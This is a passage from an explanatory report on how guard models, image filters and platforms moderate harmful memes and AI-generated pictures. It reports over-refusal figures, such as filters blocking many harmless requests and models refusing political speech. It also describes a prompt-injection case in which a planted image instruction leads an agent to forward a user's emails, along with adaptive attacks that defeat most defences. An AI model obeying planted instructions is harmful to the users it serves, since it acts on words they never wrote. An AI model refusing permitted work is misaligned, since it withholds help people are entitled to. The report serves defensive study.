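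GuardReasoner-Omni 7B looks much better, with 73% on SIUO and 100% on VLSBench, another benchmark that pairs safe text with unsafe pictures. Its developers list VLSBench among the sources of their training data, so the 100% may partly result from training on that benchmark's data. The SIUO figure is the better guide, but only if the guard doesn't also flag harmless combinations.

Saha and colleagues tested this by comparing verdicts on pairs that, like benign confounders, differ in one part. In 457 pairs, the picture stayed the same and the caption changed from harmful to harmless, so an ideal model would change its verdict every time. For almost every model and way of prompting, the verdict changed in fewer than half of the pairs, and both verdicts were right in at most 35%. In 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes, where the picture changed instead, both were right in at most 25%. A model can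 therefore catch many harmful combinations based mainly on the picture, with the caption having little effect on its verdict.

OCR doesn't help with these cases, because it would extract "I want to fly" without the roof. Guards need training examples whose meaning depends on both the picture and the text, and some developers now make them. The SingGuard team generated examples by starting with a harmful purpose and splitting the evidence for it between the picture and the text. It also built a benchmark of 56,340 items that includes such cases. An AI provider can also use the rest of the conversation as evidence. If someone sends the rooftop photograph after an hour of messages about despair, those messages are much stronger evidence of what the person means than the caption is.

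### Does training on text make guards worse at pictures?

Yu and colleagues argue that guards such as Llama Guard 3 Vision, Llama Guard 4 and GuardReasoner-VL are skewed towards text in both their training data and their lists of harm categories. Harms can vary by medium. For example, deception appears mainly in writing and nudity mainly in pictures. A guard that learned mostly from text may have been trained on few examples of harms in their visual forms.

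ProGuard's developers collected 29,070 examples of text, 27,954 of pictures and 30,000 of text with a picture for their guard. They had three models assign a harm category to each unsafe example and kept the example if at least two models agreed. In a check of 300 examples, people agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. ProGuard classifies content as safe or unsafe and gives a category, and it can propose a name for a harm that isn't on its list of categories.

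Zhu, Liu and colleagues' results fit the argument for some guards but not others. The table gives average F1 in percent on benchmarks of users' requests. The picture column includes pictures alone and pictures with typed text.

| Guard | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B (general model) | 76.9 | 47.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 82.0 | 92.4 |

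F1 depends on the share of harmful items in each benchmark, so the gap between a guard's text and picture scores doesn't only reflect its weakness on pictures. Comparing guards on the same benchmarks is safer. Llama Guard 4 is 17 points behind GuardReasoner-VL on text and 37 on pictures, so it does seem to have particular trouble with pictures.

GuardReasoner-Omni's score of 92.4 probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar pictures. Four of the five picture benchmarks share a name with a source of its training data. Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of only 0.78 for the same guard on VLGuard, one of those four benchmarks. They had converted the labels from many benchmarks to a common scheme, which may explain some of the difference.

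None of this proves that the balance of the training data causes the problem, because ProGuard also differs from the older guards in its categories and training method. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same guard several times, changing only the proportions of text and pictures in the data.

Balancing by medium also doesn't separate pictures that contain writing from those that don't, which matters for memes. In most of these collections, "text with a picture" means a picture accompanied by a typed message, and pictures are counted together whether or not they contain writing. A guard could train on 60,000 pictures that include few captions or screenshots, which several of the research datasets for memes also left out. Developers would need to count pictures with harmful writing separately, and include pictures with harmless writing in the same lettering so that the guard doesn't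 learn to flag captions in general.

### False alarms from familiar wording

Guards can also flag harmless requests because they contain phrases common in attacks. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took typed instructions that recur in attack benchmarks, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in the picture. They paired these at random with pictures from a benchmark of ordinary visual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of these requests, all of which the team considered harmless. It flagged only 2% of the benchmark's original questions.

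Because the pictures came from the same source, the wording probably explains most of the increase. Some of the random combinations make little sense, and real users would rarely send them, so 37% isn't Gemini's false alarm rate in normal use. But people photograph recipes, assembly diagrams and worksheets and ask for the steps. A guard that has learned to flag that phrasing would sometimes block these requests.

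In another test, the team replaced the content of unsafe items with blanks, such as an empty white picture. A guard that still flagged an item did so without evidence. The table shows the results of both tests next to those on SIUO, in percent.

| Guard | Harmful combinations caught (SIUO) | Harmless requests with attack-like wording flagged | Blanked picture items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 37 | 0 |
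| MiMo-V2.5 | 58 | 25 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 73 | 74 | 0 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 37 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, fine-tuned as a guard | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| MultiGuard | 51 | 84 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 69 | 79 | 99 |

GuardReasoner-Omni 7B flagged almost the same share of the harmless requests as of the harmful combinations, so its 73% on SIUO is weak evidence that it can judge a picture and a sentence together. It doesn't flag everything, though, since it let every blanked item through. OmniGuard had a low false alarm rate because it hardly flagged anything in either set. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's 69% on SIUO is no evidence of this ability, because it also flagged nearly every blanked item.

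Fine-tuning can make false alarms more common. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni 30B on part of their own collection, excluding the test items. It then caught 97% of the harmful requests written in pictures, up from 78%, but flagged nearly twice as many of the harmless requests and more than twice as many blanks. This may be partly because 78% of the collection is unsafe, so training may have biased the model toward flagging requests. Detectors trained on research datasets for memes may have the same problem.

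Filters also block harmless typed requests. In Zhang and colleagues' typed test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests. The differences they report imply that it also blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests chosen to look dangerous and 13 of 100 ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 81 of the harmful requests, but only 10 of the harmless ones that looked dangerous and 1 of the ordinary ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, WildGuard at these rates would block about 130 ordinary requests for every harmful one, and Llama Guard about 12.

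These mistakes resemble Instagram's removal of the breast cancer post and the errors of the meme detectors that flagged criticism of hatred. Someone wrongly blocked by an AI filter can often at least rephrase the question and try again, though this also helps anyone testing the filter's limits.

### Who refused?

When a harmful request gets no harmful answer, either the guard or the main model may have stopped it. Published results often give only the total, but Zhang and colleagues separated the two. This is easy for anyone who runs the guard, because when it blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the main model never receives the request. Each refusal therefore comes from only one of the two.

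They tested WildGuard in front of InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, with 100 requests in each combination. They put plain requests in pictures and also disguised typed requests using two published rewriting methods. In some runs WildGuard checked the disguised request, as it would in real use, and in others it checked the original.

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
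|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence, with the request in a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard was the same in every row. An attacker can choose between the first two situations by deciding where to put the words. The last can happen only in an experiment, because a real attacker who disguises a request doesn't send the original along with it. Including the original makes the guard look far better. Between 25% and 48% of requests got a harmful answer when WildGuard judged the disguised version, compared with 1% when it had the original.

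The mistake is easy to make because of how researchers store their test data. Zhang and colleagues found that each record in a widely used benchmark of image-based attacks contains both the original request and the text that the attacker sends, without marking which is which. Code that passes the wrong one to the guard will run without an error. Zhang and colleagues found no inflated results in several other published testing programs, so the mistake is not known to affect most published scores, but evaluators should check for it.

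Using the original request instead of the disguised one had a large effect on one defence, ECSO, which asks a model to recheck its answer and, if necessary, write a new one from a description of the picture. ECSO acts only when a request includes a picture, so the researchers attached an unrelated one to disguised typed requests. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO reduced harmful answers by 63 percentage points when it used the original request, and by 3 points, which could be chance, when it used the disguised version. Further tests on two open models showed that the original text helped mainly in the step that writes the new answer, because the model was more likely to refuse a harmful request that wasn't disguised. The researchers had expected it to help ECSO detect the harm.

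Measuring how much harm a guard prevents requires a comparison with no guard, not just the guard's share of refusals, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, WildGuard blocked 116 of 400 disguised requests, but harmful answers fell by only 59, so about half of its blocks didn't prevent a harmful answer.

The same problem affects comparisons between guards. When the requests were in pictures, InternVL3 and a guard that accepts pictures together stopped all 100, while InternVL3 and a text-only guard stopped 91. The guard that accepts pictures blocked 99 requests itself, but the text-only guard blocked none, and InternVL3 refused all 91. An operator who saw only the totals might decide that the cheaper text-only guard was nearly as good. If the operator later replaced InternVL3 with a model as compliant as Pixtral,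 most of the protection would disappear.

A useful evaluation of an input filter would therefore report separately how many requests the filter blocked and how many the model refused, both for typed requests and for requests in pictures. It would also give the results without the filter and state exactly what text and which pictures the filter received. It also has to include harmless requests, because the setup with the best safety score in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of them.

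Outside testers have a harder time telling a filter's blocks from a model's refusals, because a provider may run filters that it doesn't describe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost no harmful answers to the disguised requests even without an added defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a content filter run by the provider, which left nothing for ECSO to improve. They cite a 2026 study in which Hackett and Garraghan distinguished a guard's blocks from a model's refusals from outside the system, with an F1 of 0.98. Providers could publish the split without such methods, since they already know which part of their system produced each refusal.

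## Can filters catch harmful text in the pictures that AI models make?

Early image generators could barely produce readable text. A request for a shop sign produced shapes that only resembled letters, so anyone who wanted a meme had to add the caption themselves. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the improvement since then to text encoders, the parts of a generator that turn a prompt into lists of numbers. A typical generator starts with random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes a little of it at each step. Newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) combine several encoders and spell much better.

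OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that reliably puts text into pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) listed "dense text" among the model's strengths, and Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* covered its progress with other scripts. A user can now get a finished meme, a fake screenshot of a chat or a realistic protest sign with one request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. The same release added animated GIFs, whose captions can change from frame to frame, so a filter has to check more than one frame.

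New pictures also get past matching banks, which recognise only pictures that someone has already judged. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a day in 2023 when the US clearinghouse for child abuse reports received a million reports because of one viral meme. The clearinghouse coped because software could group the copies, but a million different pictures might have overwhelmed it. The 43 safety experts in the paper's workshops expected generative AI to help attackers first and defenders later. Although this is informed opinion rather than measurement, it is a reason to try to stop harmful pictures where people make them.

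### One skunk, three requests

A provider can intervene when the prompt arrives, when a language model rewrites it for the image generator, while the picture is being generated, or after it is finished. Suppose three people all get the skunk meme with the caption "love the way you smell today" from the same generator. The first asked for exactly that. The second asked for a meme mocking a classmate's smell. The third asked for a skunk holding a funny sign, and the model chose the words.

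| Request | Evidence in the prompt | Evidence in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| The skunk with that caption | The joke, but no target | The joke, but no target |
| A meme mocking a classmate's smell | The target and the intention | The joke, but no target |
| A skunk holding a funny sign | Nothing harmful | The joke, but no target |

If the provider forbids bullying, a prompt filter can stop the second request but has no reason to stop the third. A filter that receives only the finished picture has to treat all three the same.

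Requests like the third may become more common. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web and plan a picture from a basic prompt. The provider's own model may therefore write most of the words in the picture, and a prompt filter can't check them because it runs before they are written.

Even when the user supplies the words, their meaning may depend on the picture. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which refers to a disease on a hospital poster but can suggest a sexual preference when it appears beside people of a certain ethnic group. None of the text filters they tried flagged such phrases.

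### Rewriting the request

A language model can change a request instead of refusing it. For example, it could replace the skunk with roses, which would turn the insult into a compliment. The user would still get a picture, but not the one they wanted.

In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to detect harmful memes. They took memes that at least three of five vision-language models had misjudged and used a larger model to infer how someone might have designed each one, including why the maker chose each element, whether a harmless one could have replaced it, and what the maker wanted to achieve. The system links these answers in a "design concept graph" and retrieves the relevant parts when judging a new meme. With this guidance, the accuracy of one model, Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, rose from 69.9% to 81.1%.

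A small extra test used the graph to protect Qwen-Image, an image generator. The generator received requests based on known harmful memes, first directly and then after Qwen3-VL 235B had edited the prompts with the graph's help. The editing model either added instructions not to draw biased elements or replaced them with harmless ones. In one example, it could replace a "crazy lady" in a meme about parenting with parents raising children.

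| Type of meme | Harmful pictures without editing | Harmful pictures with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Misogyny | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Offensiveness | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sarcasm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Toxicity, such as violence | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The drops for racism and misogyny probably aren't due to chance alone, but the samples are too small to show precisely how well the method works. With one failure in 12, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, and with one in 10, it could be as high as 45%.

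The evaluation also has other problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Jiang and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so an editor that turned every prompt into a request for a picture of roses would have scored zero in every row. This makes the sarcasm result a little worrying, since plenty of sarcasm is harmless. They also didn't have Qwen3-VL edit the prompts without the graph, so the improvement may come from the model alone. And they built the harmful requests from the graph's guidance, which gave the editor an advantage it wouldn't have with real users.

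### Training a generator not to write certain words

Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters around it, so some researchers try to change the model itself. Kumar and colleagues tested whether such changes can suppress offensive words in images without degrading harmless ones. They put 437 offensive words into 218 prompt templates, such as one describing a panda holding a sign, and kept 100 of the words for testing.

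Their own method retrains SD3's two CLIP text encoders. GPT-4 suggested a similar but harmless replacement for each offensive word, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". Training makes each encoder's output for a prompt with the offensive word more like the output a frozen copy gives for the same prompt with the harmless word. If it works, a user who types "scumbag" gets the kind of picture that "stuff bag" would produce.

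They compared this with three existing methods. AURA dampens the parts of a network that are most active on toxic text, Safe-CLIP retrains the encoder on pairs of unsafe and safe examples, and ESD retrains a generator to steer away from unwanted concepts. ESD doesn't work with SD3, so they tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table below leaves out ESD because that model renders text too poorly for a useful comparison. They read the finished pictures with OCR and calculated two scores. F1 measures how well the characters in the picture match the requested word. The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the closest stretch of text into that word. A good method would change both scores a lot for offensive words and hardly at all for harmless ones.

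| Method | F1, harmless words | F1, offensive words | Rise in edit distance, harmless words | Rise in edit distance, offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | 90 → 58 | 93 → 56 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90 → 66 | 93 → 60 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | 90 → 60 | 93 → 69 | 0.75 | 2.05 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that their method works best, and the edit distance results support this. By F1, though, it damaged harmless words more than offensive ones. The two measures may disagree partly because generators often add text nobody asked for. A request for the word "Newspaper" can produce a whole page of print, which lowers F1 but doesn't affect this kind of edit distance. The method made harmless signs worse on both measures. At least one offensive phrase also stayed easy to read.

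This approach also can't stop the skunk meme, because its caption contains no offensive word to suppress.

### Reading the finished picture

The provider can also run OCR on the finished picture and pass the extracted words to a text filter, as platforms do. Kumar and colleagues tried this on pictures from five generators, using the text filter Detoxify. They compared it with two detectors made for visual content such as nudity and violence. The table shows the percentage of pictures each method flagged when the prompt asked for an offensive word.

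| Image generator | OCR and text filter | Stable Diffusion's filter | Multiheaded Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 91 | 46 | 16 |
| SD3 | 76 | 33 | 14 |
| Infinity | 65 | 31 | 10 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 61 | 34 | 6 |
| SDXL | 50 | 27 | 7 |

The researchers picked only words that Detoxify flags when typed. Every miss in the first column therefore comes from how the generator drew the word or how OCR read it. Often a small spelling mistake made the filter miss a word that people could still recognise.

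The 50% for SDXL may understate how well OCR works, because SDXL renders text badly and some of its pictures may have contained no readable word. FLUX renders text best of the five, and OCR did best on its pictures, so this kind of filter should improve as generators get better at rendering text. For words the user types, a prompt filter is still the better choice, because Detoxify would have caught all of these words in the prompt in less computing time. OCR is more useful for words the model adds by itself.

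Real users would also send words that Detoxify doesn't know, so even 91% is probably higher than the rate in everyday use. The test included only offensive words, so it doesn't show how often these filters would block a harmless sign.

OCR doesn't help with the skunk meme or Zhu and colleagues' rooftop example, because the words in them are harmless by themselves. Many of the guard models that Wang and colleagues tested also did poorly on such combinations of words and picture, and there is no obvious reason they would do better when an AI model made the picture.

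### Words that people notice from a distance

Some generated pictures contain words that aren't written as ordinary lettering. A well-known example shows a crowd on a city street at night. From a distance, the people's clothes form the word "OBEY".

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters could detect hateful versions of such pictures. They made 1,860 pictures from 62 hateful words and symbols, and three annotators recognised the message in 1,571 of them. The message was obvious at once in 1,031 of these, and the annotators found it in the other 540 only with help, such as a blurred or smaller copy.

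The researchers ran six moderation classifiers on these pictures and on plain images of the same words and symbols. The table shows the share of pictures with hateful words that three of the classifiers caught.

| Classifier | Words shown plainly (23 pictures) | Words formed by a scene (604 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 70% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65% | 3% |
| Google's SafeSearch | 0% | 1% |

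The results for plain words matter more for ordinary memes. Four of the six classifiers caught at most 5 of the 23, even though the words were undisguised. A provider that used one of these four as its only output filter would let through slurs that OCR could probably read.

Q16 flagged 21% of the pictures, but it may have been reacting partly to the scenery rather than the hidden words. Its rates were similar for pictures with an obvious word (23%) and a subtle one (19%). Running it on the same scenes without hidden words would show whether the scenery played a part.

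The best of nine vision-language models caught only about 10% of the harmful patterns hidden in pictures. When Qu and colleagues asked the models to describe any hidden pattern, they often failed even with simple digits. The researchers traced the problem to the models' vision encoders, which concentrate on fine detail and overlook the large shape. Blurring a picture and then increasing its contrast made detection much better, much as stepping back helps a person see the shape. A provider could run its filter on a blurred copy as well as the original at little extra cost. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need this less.

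Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked only 3% of the generated pictures, and the researchers could switch it off because they ran the model themselves. When someone switches the checker off, the social media platform's filter is the first outside filter to receive the picture.

### What OpenAI's figures cover

OpenAI tests its image filters as a complete system. It tested ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, with prompts written to produce pictures that break its rules. The table shows the results for the Sunburst version in percent. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows what share of the prompts that were blocked or led to an unsafe picture were blocked.

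| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97 |
| Extremism | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 | 100 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |

These are good results for prompts designed to cause failures, but they don't estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe pictures. The filters are noticeably weaker for wrongdoing. The share blocked is only a rough guide to how well the output filter works, because OpenAI doesn't separate prompts blocked before a picture is made from finished pictures that are withheld.

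Some categories are small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and even with no failures in 39, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. The 0.36% for hate is consistent with one unsafe picture in about 280. Across all prompts, the share of unsafe pictures shown fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.09%, but OpenAI notes that none of its differences on this measure is statistically significant.

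Software also assigned the labels, and OpenAI acknowledges that this software can make mistakes. If it missed the joke in the skunk meme, the test would count the meme as safe. The results don't separate pictures with writing from those without, so a weakness with captions could go unnoticed.

The card gives no figure for harmless requests refused. OpenAI (2025) had earlier tracked separate scores for unsafe output and unnecessary refusals in GPT-4o's image generator. At 4 billion pictures a week, filters that wrongly blocked even 1% would block 40 million. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer system card for Images 2.6, published after the September figures.

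OpenAI also checks whether its image models can write out dangerous information. In tests for Images 2.5, it asked the models questions about biology and cybersecurity, told them to draw their reasoning and a final answer, and graded the answer in the picture. The models stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI still blocks pictures that break its biology rules. Without this filter, a user who was refused a typed answer could get around the refusal by asking for the answer as a poster. OpenAI reports that the filter's recall and precision are comparable to those of its text filters.

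### What the provider knows, and what it can't know

A provider has the prompt as evidence and can also refuse before anyone receives the picture, whereas on a platform the classmate may have read the skunk meme before a reviewer does.

A provider also knows that a screenshot its own model drew is fake, whereas a platform would have to work that out. But the provider usually doesn't know what the screenshot is for. The same fake screenshot of a chat in which someone asks for a bank password could be a prop for a film, an example in a course on fraud, or part of an actual fraud. A user can explain the purpose in the prompt, but can also lie about it.

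The provider can at least mark an image as AI-generated. OpenAI marks its images with C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and an invisible watermark called SynthID. A platform that checks for these marks can find out that a supposed screenshot came from an image generator, but the marks don't show whether its words break a rule.

Once the picture leaves the provider, the platform receives the evidence about where it appears and how people react, such as a report from the classmate. Users can also add the words later. An uncaptioned picture of a skunk should pass every check a provider makes, and anyone can then type an insult on it in a photo editor.

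## Where does the comparison between platforms and AI providers fail?

The case for learning from platforms is that they and AI providers face similar problems and use similar tools. A hateful meme has the same words and picture whether someone posts it on Facebook or uploads it to a chatbot, and filters in both places have to find a few harmful items among many harmless ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's methods, and Meta now uses large language models for moderation.

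Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, extends the comparison to law and company policy. Social media and generative AI share 12 of the 21 features that Appel compares. Both moderate content, adapt to individual users and make decisions that outsiders can't easily inspect. Appel concludes that the two differ mostly in degree, and that regulators could save time and avoid known mistakes by studying social media first.

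Counting features can't settle the matter, though, because one difference may be more important than all the similarities.

### One reader may be enough

Much of the harm from a hateful meme depends on how many people see it. If 10,000 people would have seen it and the platform removes it after 200 have, the platform prevents 98% of the views. Platforms therefore have good reason to measure prevalence in views and to review widely shared posts first. But a picture with usable instructions for a weapon could do its harm after one person has read it. Removing it the next day would achieve little, and a view-based measure would count it as one view among billions.

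This affects where an operator should set a filter's threshold. If *p* is the probability that an item is harmful, blocking it reduces expected harm when:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

A blocking threshold that suits hateful memes could be far too lenient for dangerous instructions. Suppose that missing a hateful meme is 9 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The operator should then block anything with more than a 10% chance of being hateful. If missing weapon instructions is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1%. Among items near that threshold, the filter would block almost a thousand harmless ones for each harmful one. These ratios are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, partly because the reader might find the same instructions elsewhere or be unable to use them.

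The differences depend more on the kind of harm than on the kind of company. The skunk meme may do harm even if the only person who sees it is the classmate it mocks, and a scammer on a platform needs only one victim. A hateful meme from an image generator may hurt nobody until its maker posts it. Kelley and colleagues also found that the kind of harm and the scale of attackers' operations differ between fields such as scams and violent extremism, and they recommend separate measures for each.

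Matching banks suit some harms better than others. According to Kelley and colleagues, an industry database of terrorist material held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Such a database is of little use against instructions that a model has just written for one user.

### Fifty tries in private

Anyone who sees a violating post on a social media platform can report it, but other people can't see a private chat with an AI model. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* invites people to report chats that others have shared. If a user keeps a chat private, only the provider's own systems are likely to notice repeated attempts to get past a filter.

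If each attempt has a 2% chance of passing the filter and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5%, the filter could pass only about one attempt in a thousand.

Attempts aren't independent, because they go to the same filter and usually have the same aim. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same input and blocks a request once, it will block all 50 identical attempts. The 2% may also be an average over easy and hard requests. The table shows how much this matters.

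| Assumption | Chance that at least one attempt passes |
|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance | 64% |
| 50 attempts; half of users have a 4% chance each time, the rest have none | 44% |
| 50 attempts; 2% of users always succeed, the rest never do | 2% |
| Independent attempts with a 2% chance, but the provider closes the account after five blocks | 10% |

The true figure can also be higher than 64%, since a refusal gives the user some information about what to change. A single pass rate therefore doesn't measure how well a filter would withstand a persistent user. To measure that, testers have to let someone keep trying and record how many attempts it takes to get past the filter.

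The last row shows why monitoring accounts can help more than a modest improvement in the filter. Halving the pass rate to 1% would reduce the first figure only to 39%. OpenAI can warn accounts that try to bypass its safeguards, and it considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations when it decides on a penalty. Appel recommends that AI providers adopt a similar range of responses from social media, including warnings, strikes and limits on how much a past abuser can use the model.

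Strikes are less effective against someone who can open ten accounts, who then has 50 attempts again. They can also punish heavy users who do nothing wrong. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the provider closes an account after five flags, a person who sends 500 harmless requests has about a 56% chance of losing the account. That calculation assumes independent errors, and the chance could be higher for a nurse or a novelist who keeps returning to one sensitive subject. The provider can reduce the problem by counting flags only over a short period, giving more weight to serious ones and having a person review them before closing an account.

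Generative AI can reduce the work involved in both attempting abuse and monitoring for it. Kelley and colleagues held six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with experts on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and extremism. The experts described scammers who supervise many chatbots that write to victims, instead of writing to each victim themselves. A child safety specialist said that reports sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stayed much the same. But the experts also expected defenders to use the technology to detect harmful content at scale, conduct investigations and spare moderators some of the distress of the work.

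One harassment expert observed people experimenting with commercial chatbots, then moving to open models as the chatbots gained safeguards. A person who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to monitor, so a provider's monitoring, however good, covers only people who keep using its service.

### Words that give orders

The older software that platforms used to read memes only transcribed the text, but a language model may also follow instructions contained in the text. The model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as parts of one input, so someone can plant text in a page or picture that the model may treat as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection.

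Instructions in images are most dangerous for AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. Suppose a person asks an agent to compare hotels, and a picture on one hotel's website contains an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's emails to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the user is harmed by words they didn't write and may never have noticed.

Most of the filters described so far are meant to catch users who want something harmful, but here the user is the victim. The planted words may also break no content rule. "Forward my latest emails" is an ordinary request from the account's owner. It becomes harmful when someone else wrote it, and a classifier can't identify the writer from the words or the picture alone.

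Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add detectors for them. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Such results can depend heavily on how hard the attackers try. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Detectors for altered memes have the same weakness when developers test them only on changes they already know.

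Another approach is to limit what planted text can make an agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted pages but can't use any tools, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and where it may go. In the hotel example, the plan has no step for sending email, and the planted line can't add one. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. But the system can't stop a page from giving a false price for a room.

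A detector that checks only typed text would miss instructions planted in a picture, just as the text-only guards in Zhang and colleagues' experiment missed users' harmful requests. Limits on an agent's tools apply even when the detector misses the instructions.

A meme with text addressed to a platform's moderation model is less dangerous if the model can only return a verdict. The model might wrongly approve the meme, but it can't take other actions, such as sending emails.

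### What each company knows about the sender

A platform can use the poster's account, the typed caption and the replies to judge the skunk meme, whereas an AI provider has the conversation with the user. The user under suspicion writes much of that conversation and can invent a harmless purpose, while replies on a platform come from other people, who may object to the meme or explain the joke. But a model can ask what a picture is for before it answers, and a platform's filter normally has to judge the post as it is.

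More context doesn't guarantee better decisions. Most models tested on M3 became slightly less accurate when they received the post along with the meme. Models may also give weight to the wrong part of the context, as a test in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) suggests. The Board asked models for flyers and poems criticising various governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones.

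Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* describes a test of ten models, which often cited local laws when refusing requests. The researchers had sent the requests from Australia, where no such laws exist. The models seem to have mistaken the country being criticized for the user's country. These were text requests, but an image generator could make the same mistake when asked for a protest sign. A filter that received the user's location with the request might avoid it.

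Sometimes an AI provider has almost no context. If a company builds its own app on a provider's model, the provider may receive only the messages that the app passes on, all from the company's account. The provider may then be unable to tell whether one person made 50 attempts or 50 people made one each.

Using more of the conversation also reduces users' privacy somewhat. A provider that stores and connects private conversations to catch misuse intrudes more than a platform that reads the replies under a public post, because those replies are meant for others to read, while a chat may contain medical details or a confession.

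### Who can correct a mistake?

Platforms rely partly on user reports, appeals and outside bodies to correct their filters' mistakes. ChatGPT has some of these, but they mostly cover penalties and shared content, not the model's answers.

| | Facebook and Instagram | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by other people | On posts they can see | On shared chats and other shared content |
| Appeal to the company | Against removals and account penalties | Against account penalties, warnings and limits on sharing |
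| Outside review of single decisions | Oversight Board; dispute bodies in the EU | EU rules provide for it in some cases, but neither Appeals Centre Europe nor the Oversight Board covers ChatGPT |
| Accuracy figures for automated moderation | Required in the EU | Required in the EU for services under the same law |

OpenAI's list of enforcement actions includes closing accounts, issuing warnings and blocking the sharing of content, but not ordinary refusals by the model. Appel points out that users often can't recognise moderation by an AI model, because the model usually gives some reply and may not explain what it left out. OpenAI's safe-completions make moderation harder to recognise, because a person who gets a polite general answer may not realise there was anything to appeal.

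A reporting form also helps only if someone acts on the reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and submitted 20 reports of harmful content through OpenAI's EU form, and 19 got no response. Twenty reports from one invented user are a small sample, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying, though a real 13-year-old would have had no way to know that.

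OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* deals with ChatGPT, its search function, customised chatbots called GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The company reports in the EU's standard format, which should allow comparison with platforms, but some of its counting methods aren't obvious. For example, it includes warnings under suspensions of service and counts two actions on one item separately. Someone comparing its suspensions with another company's could easily think OpenAI was stricter than it is.

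Other published numbers cover only what a company found. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Like a platform's total of removed posts, that figure leaves out whatever the company missed. According to the anonymous website No AI Lockout, Anthropic publishes outcomes for account bans and appeals, while OpenAI has no comparable public table.

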